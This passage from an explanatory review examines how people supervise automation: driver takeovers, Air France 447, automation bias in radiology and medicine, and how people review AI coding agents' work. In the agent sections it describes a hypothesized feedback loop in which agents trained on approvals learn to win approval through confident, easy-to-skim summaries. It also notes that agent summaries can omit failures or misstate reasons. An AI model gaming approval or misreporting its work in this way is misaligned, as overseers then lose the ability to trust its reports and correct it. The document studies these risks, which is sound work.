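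Investigators see only the failures that drivers did not catch. If drivers corrected the car a thousand times for every crash, none of those corrections would appear in their records. The records can show that supervision sometimes fails even when drivers had plenty of time to react, but not how often it fails or whether Level 2 driving is more dangerous than driving by hand.

Comparing crash rates would come closer to an answer. The comparison has to account for people using these systems mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway. It also has to separate the effect of Level 2 features from that of the automatic emergency braking that usually comes with them. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported analyses of Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented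 crashes. This is disappointing, since carmakers promote the technology partly on safety, but it is far from evidence that the technology makes driving more dangerous.

### Deciding, acting and watching

The laboratory and road results don't conflict, because "intermediate" automation gave people a different job in each. In the 1995 experiment, the person made each decision or could stop it, whereas the driver of a Level 2 car makes almost none while things go well. The most plausible reading is that people stay informed when they must use what they know to choose or act, and lose track when they only have to watch. This would explain why intermediate automation looks like a remedy in the laboratory studies and a hazard in the road studies.

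The evidence for this reading is moderate at best. The navigation and flight experiments support it. So does the jump at the boundary between analysing information and selecting actions, though that depends on two studies of recovery. The later experiment by Endsley and Kaber supports it for acting but not for choosing, because awareness improved when the machine chose. The nuclear study found no harm. The car studies are consistent with the reading but don't test it, because a Level 2 system takes over the driver's decisions and physical steering at once.

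Approval is hard to classify as either deciding or monitoring. The person formally makes each decision, but after approving several hundred sound suggestions in a row, they may agree to the next one without working through it, and their job has then become monitoring. Neither the ten-level scale nor the four stages shows this change, because the allocation of tasks stays the same.

If monitoring is the problem, designers could also eliminate the supervising job. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) lists this first among six possible solutions, and for cars it would mean skipping Level 2. In the paper's survey of influential research on human supervision of automation, fewer than about 5% of the studies recommended this kind of solution. Most proposed supporting the person's understanding or using information from the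 surroundings, which assumes that the supervising job will continue.

A direct test would compare two versions of the same car. Both would steer and control speed, and they would differ only in whether the driver decides when to change lanes or overtake. After some months of ordinary use, the automation in each would fail once, without warning, on a closed track. If the drivers who made those decisions recovered no better than the others, the case for keeping people involved by leaving them decisions would be much weaker.

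## Taking over when the automation fails

A person who has been watching a machine, or doing something else while it works, may have only seconds to take control when it fails. Suppose someone in a Level 3 car is reading a message on a phone at 120 km/h, and a crashed car blocks the lane ahead. The system sounds a request to intervene seven seconds before it would hit the obstacle, which is then 233 metres away. The person has to:

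1. hear the request and look up at the road;
2. put down the phone, take the wheel and move a foot to the pedals;
3. find the obstacle and check whether the next lane is free;
4. choose between braking and steering around it;
5. act, and then keep the car stable.

If the system fails without a request, the person first has to notice that something is wrong.

These steps overlap, and the physical ones can finish before the mental ones. A warning tone signals the driver to take the wheel but doesn't give the reason, so the driver can be holding the wheel and already braking or swerving before they understand what is in front of them.

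### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver first steered, braked or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and a car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres in that time.

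The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between these averages rather than between individual drivers, so a carmaker can't use it to work out what share of drivers would need more than five seconds, for example. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

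Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of cause. The table lists the average differences that were statistically significant.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device instead of not using one | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device instead of no task | +0.29 s |
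| Request to take over instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |

Drivers took longer to take control when the situation was less urgent. Across all the studies, they took an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues think drivers with more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their position first, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. In several of the studies, drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

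The effect of a handheld device is less certain than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to hold other conditions constant, a device raised the average takeover time in an urgent situation from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car would travel an extra 19 metres by this estimate, or 44 metres by the table's. Part of the delay is physical. In a separate experiment by Zhang and other researchers, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the request. But processing a request is much simpler than working out what the traffic is doing.

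Averages also don't show the drivers who matter most for safety, those who take far longer than usual. The studies with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread between drivers (the correlation was 0.82). In an invented example, takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If drivers had 7 seconds to take over, about 2% would be too late. If using a phone added 1.33 seconds to the average, an increase of less than half, and the spread grew in proportion, about 10% would be too late, five times as many.

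Average takeover times on the road could be longer or shorter than those in the studies. Most of the experiments tested the same people several times, whereas a car owner might drive for months before the first takeover. The averages also leave out people who never responded. On the other hand, nobody is in danger in a simulator, so participants have less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

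*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people driving by hand in a simulator with people supervising a system that needed no hands on the wheel. It found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later when supervising, and came closer in time to a collision. For one event, automation also affected how soon they first looked at the hazard, but the researchers suspected this was due to chance. Supervising seems to have delayed drivers' actions more clearly than it delayed their first look at the hazard.

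### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it

In the Volvo track test, some drivers who were watching the road still took over too late. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation. Each rode for about 30 minutes in a car that steered itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved, revealing either a full rubbish bag or a stationary balloon car about three seconds before the test car would reach it. The driver could also have seen the object from a bend about ten seconds earlier.

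In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, and warnings appeared if drivers looked away too long. The 16 people in the second experiment read a manual about the system's limits. The 60 people in the third had half an hour of training, with videos showing that the system would miss some obstacles. Half of these drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The warnings kept most people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers in the two experiments (28%) hit the obstacle.

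| Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Second experiment | 5 of 16 |
| Third experiment, hands free | 7 of 30 |
| Third experiment, hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |

Having hands on the wheel made no significant difference. Seven of the nine drivers in that group who crashed were holding the wheel shortly beforehand.

Victor and colleagues call this a failure of expectation. In an ordinary car, a driver who sees an obstacle knows they have to avoid it. A supervising driver also has to predict whether the car will act, and these drivers had just watched it drive almost perfectly for half an hour. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers had only three seconds, so waiting one second to see whether the car would brake would use a third of the time. The drivers who crashed also rated their trust in the car's ability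 to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings after the event, so they may have reported high trust partly to explain why they crashed.

Attention still mattered. In the third experiment, six of the nine drivers who looked away from the road at least briefly in the last five seconds hit the obstacle, compared with ten of the 51 who kept looking. Looking away made a crash much more likely, but most of the drivers who crashed had not looked away. Some of them may have looked at the obstacle without taking it in, as Victor and colleagues acknowledge.

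The setting could also have made people slower to act. Two researchers sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some participants said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove the same route by hand, so the experiments cannot show how many of the crashes automation caused.

One earlier failure was not enough to correct drivers' expectation. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the obstacle, a bag, appeared. Six of the 16 drivers let the car drift, and about as many later hit the bag.

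### Air France 447

Airline pilots usually have more time to take over than drivers do, but the extra time does not help if they misunderstand what has failed. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators published their final report in 2012. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls as the aircraft flew at night through a region of tropical storms.

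Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the measurements disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The aircraft was in almost level flight at about 35,000 feet, and its engines and controls worked. But it was difficult to fly by hand for several reasons:

- It was near the upper limit of the speeds and altitudes at which it could fly, so a large climb would soon leave it too slow.
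- It was in turbulence, and rolled 8 degrees to the right in the two seconds after the autopilot disconnected.
- Its flight computers had switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which they no longer prevented a stall and the aircraft responded differently in roll.
- Engine thrust was slightly below what level flight required.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The flight recorders show that the situation changed quickly.

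| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot on the right says "I have the controls" and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The airspeed on the left display is correct again, with the aircraft at about 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the copilot raises the nose further |
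| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

This was an excellent response if judged only by takeover time. The copilot took control almost at once, and both men noticed the airspeed problem within seconds. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The cockpit screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but did not show that the airspeed readings were wrong. The copilot on the left read these messages aloud, and the investigators think the list may have made the fault seem much more complicated than it was.

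About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three airspeed displays agreed again, but by then the pilot's inputs had created a more dangerous problem than the original fault. His colleague had noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, and he had lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. The investigators could explain his first pull on the stick by surprise and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, but they were not confident about why he kept pulling. He might have been concentrating on the roll, or acting on an earlier wish to climb above the clouds.

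Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. According to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), the chief investigator said the two men never understood that the aircraft was in a stall. The investigators think the pilot flying may have feared he was going too fast, which would have given him a reason to raise the nose and reduce thrust. For part of this time, his display also showed guidance to raise the nose.

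The warning then became misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the measured airspeeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. Later the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, but this made the airspeeds valid again and the warning restarted. Anyone judging by the sound would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the problem. The captain returned in the middle of this without having seen how it began, and did not identify the stall either.

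The pilots also stopped working as a team. At one point the copilot on the left took control and the other immediately took it back, both without saying so. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators as saying that the failed attempts to understand the situation and the breakdown in cooperation "fed on each other".

The investigators studied earlier cases of false airspeed at cruising altitude and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. None had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. It would therefore be too simple to blame the accident on two unusually poor pilots. This flight differed from the earlier cases in its long climb, which left the crew very little time to work out what was wrong.

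### Skills that fade without use

The crash is weak evidence that automation erodes flying skill, though it is often cited for that. The investigators found that the pilots lacked training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose. To show that a skill has faded, a researcher needs to know how good it was before.

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls had held up well, but they had become significantly worse at the mental part of the job, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

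Airline pilots who use automation still fly every week, so they might keep these mental skills by following what the computer does. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and all its guidance switched off, and none practised navigating without the flight management computer.

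The pilots' handling was mostly sound. During the descent towards the airport, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses when flying by hand with only basic instruments, and from none with the autopilot. They missed five of 48 assigned altitudes by hand and one with the autopilot. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few pilots, a moderate loss of skill could easily go undetected.

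Navigating without the computer went much worse. Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Most of the serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what had to happen next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

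The researchers also introduced faults after secretly disabling the system that alerts pilots to them. In one case, the altimeter in front of the pilot began to give false readings. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but five of the 16 did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude.

Another fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, much like the one on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots diagnosed it correctly, but 15 also let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning activated. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, unlike the pilot flying Air France 447, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. The researchers had told the other pilot in the cockpit not to point out problems or offer advice, so a normal crew might have done better.

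Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow the computer's work, and lose them if their minds wander. At intervals during the flights, they asked pilots whether they were thinking about the task. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It is also unclear whether these pilots had lost their skills over years of letting their minds wander or were distracted during the test.

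The study tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that flew regularly without automation, so it shows that these pilots were better at handling the aircraft than at navigating without the computer, but not how much either skill had declined. Its conclusion about skills fading depends on the pilots' memories of thorough early training and on agreement with the 1971 experiment. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faults than those who did not, which is hard to explain if lack of practice was the main problem. Their practice may have covered only a few familiar faults.

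In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors had begun using AI to help detect growths. Doctors found growths in a smaller share of the later examinations. This comparison is closer to a direct measurement of lost skill than a single test of experienced pilots.

But the study was observational, so AI may not have caused the decline. Patients, staffing or workload may have changed between the two periods, and once a clinic has an AI system, the examinations done without it may involve different kinds of patients. If the doctors did find less, they may have been searching less carefully because they had grown used to help. A reminder might correct that more easily than it would restore a lost skill. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI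 for several months and others to work without it, then have both groups examine comparable patients unaided.

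## Checking a machine's answers and an AI agent's work

Many machines give people a finished answer to judge instead of a process to watch. For example, a program suggests a rating for a mammogram, or an AI agent returns a piece of code, and a person decides whether to accept it. The person usually has more time than the few seconds a driver gets to take over from an automated car, but still has to decide how closely to look and what to look for.

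People sometimes follow a machine's advice, or take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well, instead of checking for themselves. Researchers call this automation bias and distinguish two errors it causes. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a pilot overlooks an engine fire because no alert appeared. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alert.

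Omission errors are hard to distinguish from the missed failures that researchers attribute to complacency. Commission errors are more puzzling, because the person misses the mistake even though the machine has drawn their attention to the matter.

### Advice that the instruments contradict

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the main results, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method. Eighty students each kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half of them, an aid announced events and recommended responses. These students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

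The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong advice about another 6. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong advice, even though the gauges or the map contradicted it.

Skitka's averages also show what happened on the other 88 events. The figure for wrong advice in the last column is the total minus the other averages.

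| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave the wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score because its help with the 88 ordinary events outweighed the harm on the other 12. But it introduced mistakes that people working alone hardly ever made. The results slightly overstate how well both groups did on the six unannounced events, because the researchers counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event.

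The aid announced 94% of events, but students thought on average that it announced about 81%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they relied on it. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong advice (correlation 0.66). They answered that question after the session, though, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

Skitka suspected that people treat an aid somewhat like a colleague, and put in less effort when someone else shares the job. If so, adding a second person might not help. In another experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students working alone. Neither an instruction to verify every recommendation nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error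 beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary instructions, but they overlooked just as many unannounced events.

Professional pilots follow false alerts too. In simulated flights described by Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators. The same pilots later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so asking people whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

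The pilots in that study who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make some pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from following wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

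*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, gives the size of each group.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

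Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. That group had only five people, so its exact error rate is uncertain.

The suggestion strongly influenced the radiologists, but they still used their own judgement. Even when the suggestion was right, all three groups chose a different category about a fifth of the time.

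These rates compare the radiologists' ratings after right and wrong suggestions. Without ratings of the same mammograms with no suggestion, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the help of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Twelve errors in 40 is a high rate for a product a hospital would buy. With a better product, radiologists would see fewer wrong suggestions but would have less reason to expect one.

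The usual explanation of complacency, competition for attention, does not fit this experiment well because the radiologists had only one task. Seeing a category first may have changed what they noticed in the image. They may also have noticed that the category conflicted with the image and decided that the machine was more likely to be right.

That decision can be reasonable. Suppose a machine is right in 94% of yes-or-no cases and a person in 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in

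0.94 × 0.20 + 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.188 + 0.048 = 0.236

of cases, and the machine is right in 0.188/0.236, or about 80%, of those disagreements. Someone who knows nothing else about a disagreement should give way. But a person who always gives way corrects none of the machine's errors, so their review adds nothing. To be useful, they need some way to recognise which disagreements they should win, such as a feature in the image that the machine is known to misread.

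A radiologist who had just seen ten correct suggestions could cite that record to justify deferring to the machine. Skitka's students had no such justification for trusting the machine over their gauges, because they knew the gauges were always right.

### Doctors using language models

Language models give doctors written reasons along with a diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. More recent trials have measured what happens when the model is wrong.

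*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

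Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Half of the cases contained an error, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The comparison group received error-free advice, which no real system provides. The trial therefore shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among trained doctors who were free to ignore it. It doesn't show that doctors would have done better without ChatGPT.

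Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a better method to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. The researchers could then count how often doctors made the assistant's mistake without having seen it.

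When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. By these estimates, most of the agreement would have happened anyway, perhaps because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the machine. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance. Without the comparison to doctors who couldn't see the suggestions, an experimenter might have attributed the whole 55.8% to automation bias.

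The assistant also helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without it could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

How a model presents its answer may affect how people use it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in a radiology experiment. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, an article about the results, doctors did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

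*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign that doctors were copying a model. Some of the doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA, and a classification program did hardly better than chance at identifying them from their clinical notes. Wholesale copying would probably have made their notes easier to identify. The test is less suited to detecting an occasional wrong suggestion that a doctor adopts in their own words, which is the kind of error the laboratory trials created.

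### Reviewing work that an agent did

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions. A coding agent might read a set of files, change several, run tests, fix what fails and report that the job is done. The person who checks an agent's work may have to judge dozens of connected decisions, while a radiologist checks one rating against one image.

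Longer tasks give errors more chances to occur. If each of 50 steps has a 0.99 probability of being correct, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the probability that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. About four jobs in ten would then contain an error for the reviewer to find, even though almost every step is correct. Agents do correct some of their own mistakes, so the real share of jobs with errors may be lower. The mistakes that remain are the ones the agent's own tests did not reveal.

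The reviewer also lacks knowledge that people normally gain by doing a job. A programmer who wrote a function remembers which cases were awkward and which shortcuts they took, but one who reviews an agent's function has to reconstruct those choices from the code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the record of an agent's work is long, appears quickly and is spread over several components. The agent's own summary is easier to read, but it can leave out a failure or misstate why the agent acted.

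Reviewing some work properly takes about as long as doing it. To check a calculation from raw data, for example, a person may have to repeat most of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. They therefore check less when the output is hard to check without help.

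The volume of agents' work adds to the problem. Suppose a programmer has four hours a day for review, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. They can carefully review eight changes a day, however fast the agents work. If agents produce 24 changes a day, the programmer can accept 16 without review, let 16 wait, or spend only ten minutes on each of the 24.

### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested how well people review a coding agent's work. The 36 participants, who knew at least basic Python, were given six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong, and the automatic checks failed with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the last two it contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions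 warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent wrote code to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident after a failure as after a success. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not.

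Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Part of the extra time went to repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes of review would have caught the missed defects.

By going through participants' messages, tests and edits, Dissanayake and colleagues could see where the checking broke down.

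| Step reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Received the code | 71 |
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path. The most common failure was running only irrelevant checks. Many people reran the example or asked the agent to check its own work. Reviewers ran extra checks in 65 of the 71 cases, and an employer who recorded only that would have been satisfied with all 65. In five of them, people had the evidence but did not see what it meant.

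The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

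Success rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and one said the result had made them suspect a trap. The suspicion was justified, since four of the six tasks contained a defect. Ordinary work probably contains far fewer defects, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. On the other hand, participants had little at stake, as one of them said, and might have checked more carefully at work.

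The experiment also had no group that reviewed code written by a person. Human reviewers miss defects in each other's work too, so the 43 failures cannot all be attributed to AI.

One result seems to show that vigilance rises after a visible failure and then fades. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are very small. The 11 tasks came from six people, and two more fixes would have raised their rate from 9% to 27%. The difference was only just significant in the main test (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

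Fading alertness alone also does not explain how far the success rate fell. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the failure made them more alert and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell far below that. A correct task might have actively reassured people, or these six might have been unlucky.

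### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. When the requests keep coming, people may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues see this as one part of a larger problem. In their position paper they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", in these steps:

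1. Overseeing an agent requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. People keep these abilities by doing the task, and an agent does it for them.
3. As people use agents more, they become worse at judging the agents' work.
4. Their approvals then mean less, but developers may still treat them as evidence of success and use them in training.
5. Agents trained in this way could become better at getting approval, for example by writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

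The first step is well supported. The coding experiment shows that people need to know what could go wrong before they can test for it, and the skilled programmers in it did better.

Evidence for the second and third steps is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's reports of losing concentration and skill, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is different from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't measure lost skill. The observational study of colonoscopy is more direct evidence because it examined doctors' unaided work, but the AI in that study was not an agent.

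None of this research measures people's ability to oversee agents before and after months of doing it. The coding experiment offers weak evidence against a rapid decline in that ability, since frequent users of agents did not do worse than others. But more capable programmers may choose to use agents more, which could hide a loss. Participants also improved between rounds, so people can learn from reviewing an agent's work when they find out what they missed.

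The argument also does not separate two possible causes. People may lose skill because they have stopped doing the task, or because reviewing is tiring and dull. Someone who writes code in the morning and reviews an agent's code in the afternoon would be protected against the first but not the second. "Oversight degrades the overseer" suggests that reviewing itself causes the loss of skill, but most of the evidence concerns people who have handed over the work.

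The fourth and fifth steps are a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a potential one. The reasoning holds if approvals are an important part of the training signal and nobody checks them against the quality of the work. If developers also test whether the code runs correctly, an agent gains less from a reviewer who approves everything.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and keeping track of a plan while it runs is much harder. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly. They do not expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, because people rarely read explanations closely and may trust the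 system more because of them. These are reasons adaptation might fail, but only studies over time can show whether it will.

### When approving less is sensible

A person who stops approving each step may have become careless, or may have learned where their attention is useful. The approval rate alone doesn't show which. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day and two are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the requests, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

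If each request takes 30 seconds to read properly, the perfect reviewer spends 100 minutes a day to stop two mistakes. It could be better to let the agent proceed and interrupt it when something looks wrong, or to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Before the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several described making this kind of choice, checking important work more closely and letting the rest through. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless", which sounds like complacency but could also describe someone who checks a reliable machine less often.

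The same reasoning applies to finished work. Let q be the chance that the work contains a defect, d the share of defects that a review finds, L the cost of a defect that gets through, and r the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

q × d × L > r

In an invented example, 5% of an agent's jobs contain a defect. A five-minute check finds 30% of the defects, and a 40-minute review finds 80%. The longer review takes 35 extra minutes and finds a defect in an extra 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5%, of jobs. The extra time is worthwhile only if a missed defect causes more than 35/0.025 = 1,400 minutes of work, or about 23 hours. A defect in a script that someone will use once causes much less work than that, while one in a billing system could cause far more.

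Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since they too want designers to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement. The disagreement is about whether people can tell when they need to look more closely. Letting an agent run and interrupting it works if the user can see mistakes in time and reverse them. A user can stop an agent that is visibly editing the wrong file, but a deleted file may be gone before they react, and a defect with no visible signs gives them no reason to interrupt. Participants in the coding experiment were mostly confident in the faulty solutions they handed over, so they would not have known to review them again.

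## How well people and machines perform together

A person can become a worse monitor while the work as a whole gets better, as in the earlier driving example. The same calculation applies to the errors in a machine's decisions:

uncaught errors = machine error rate × (1 − human catch rate)

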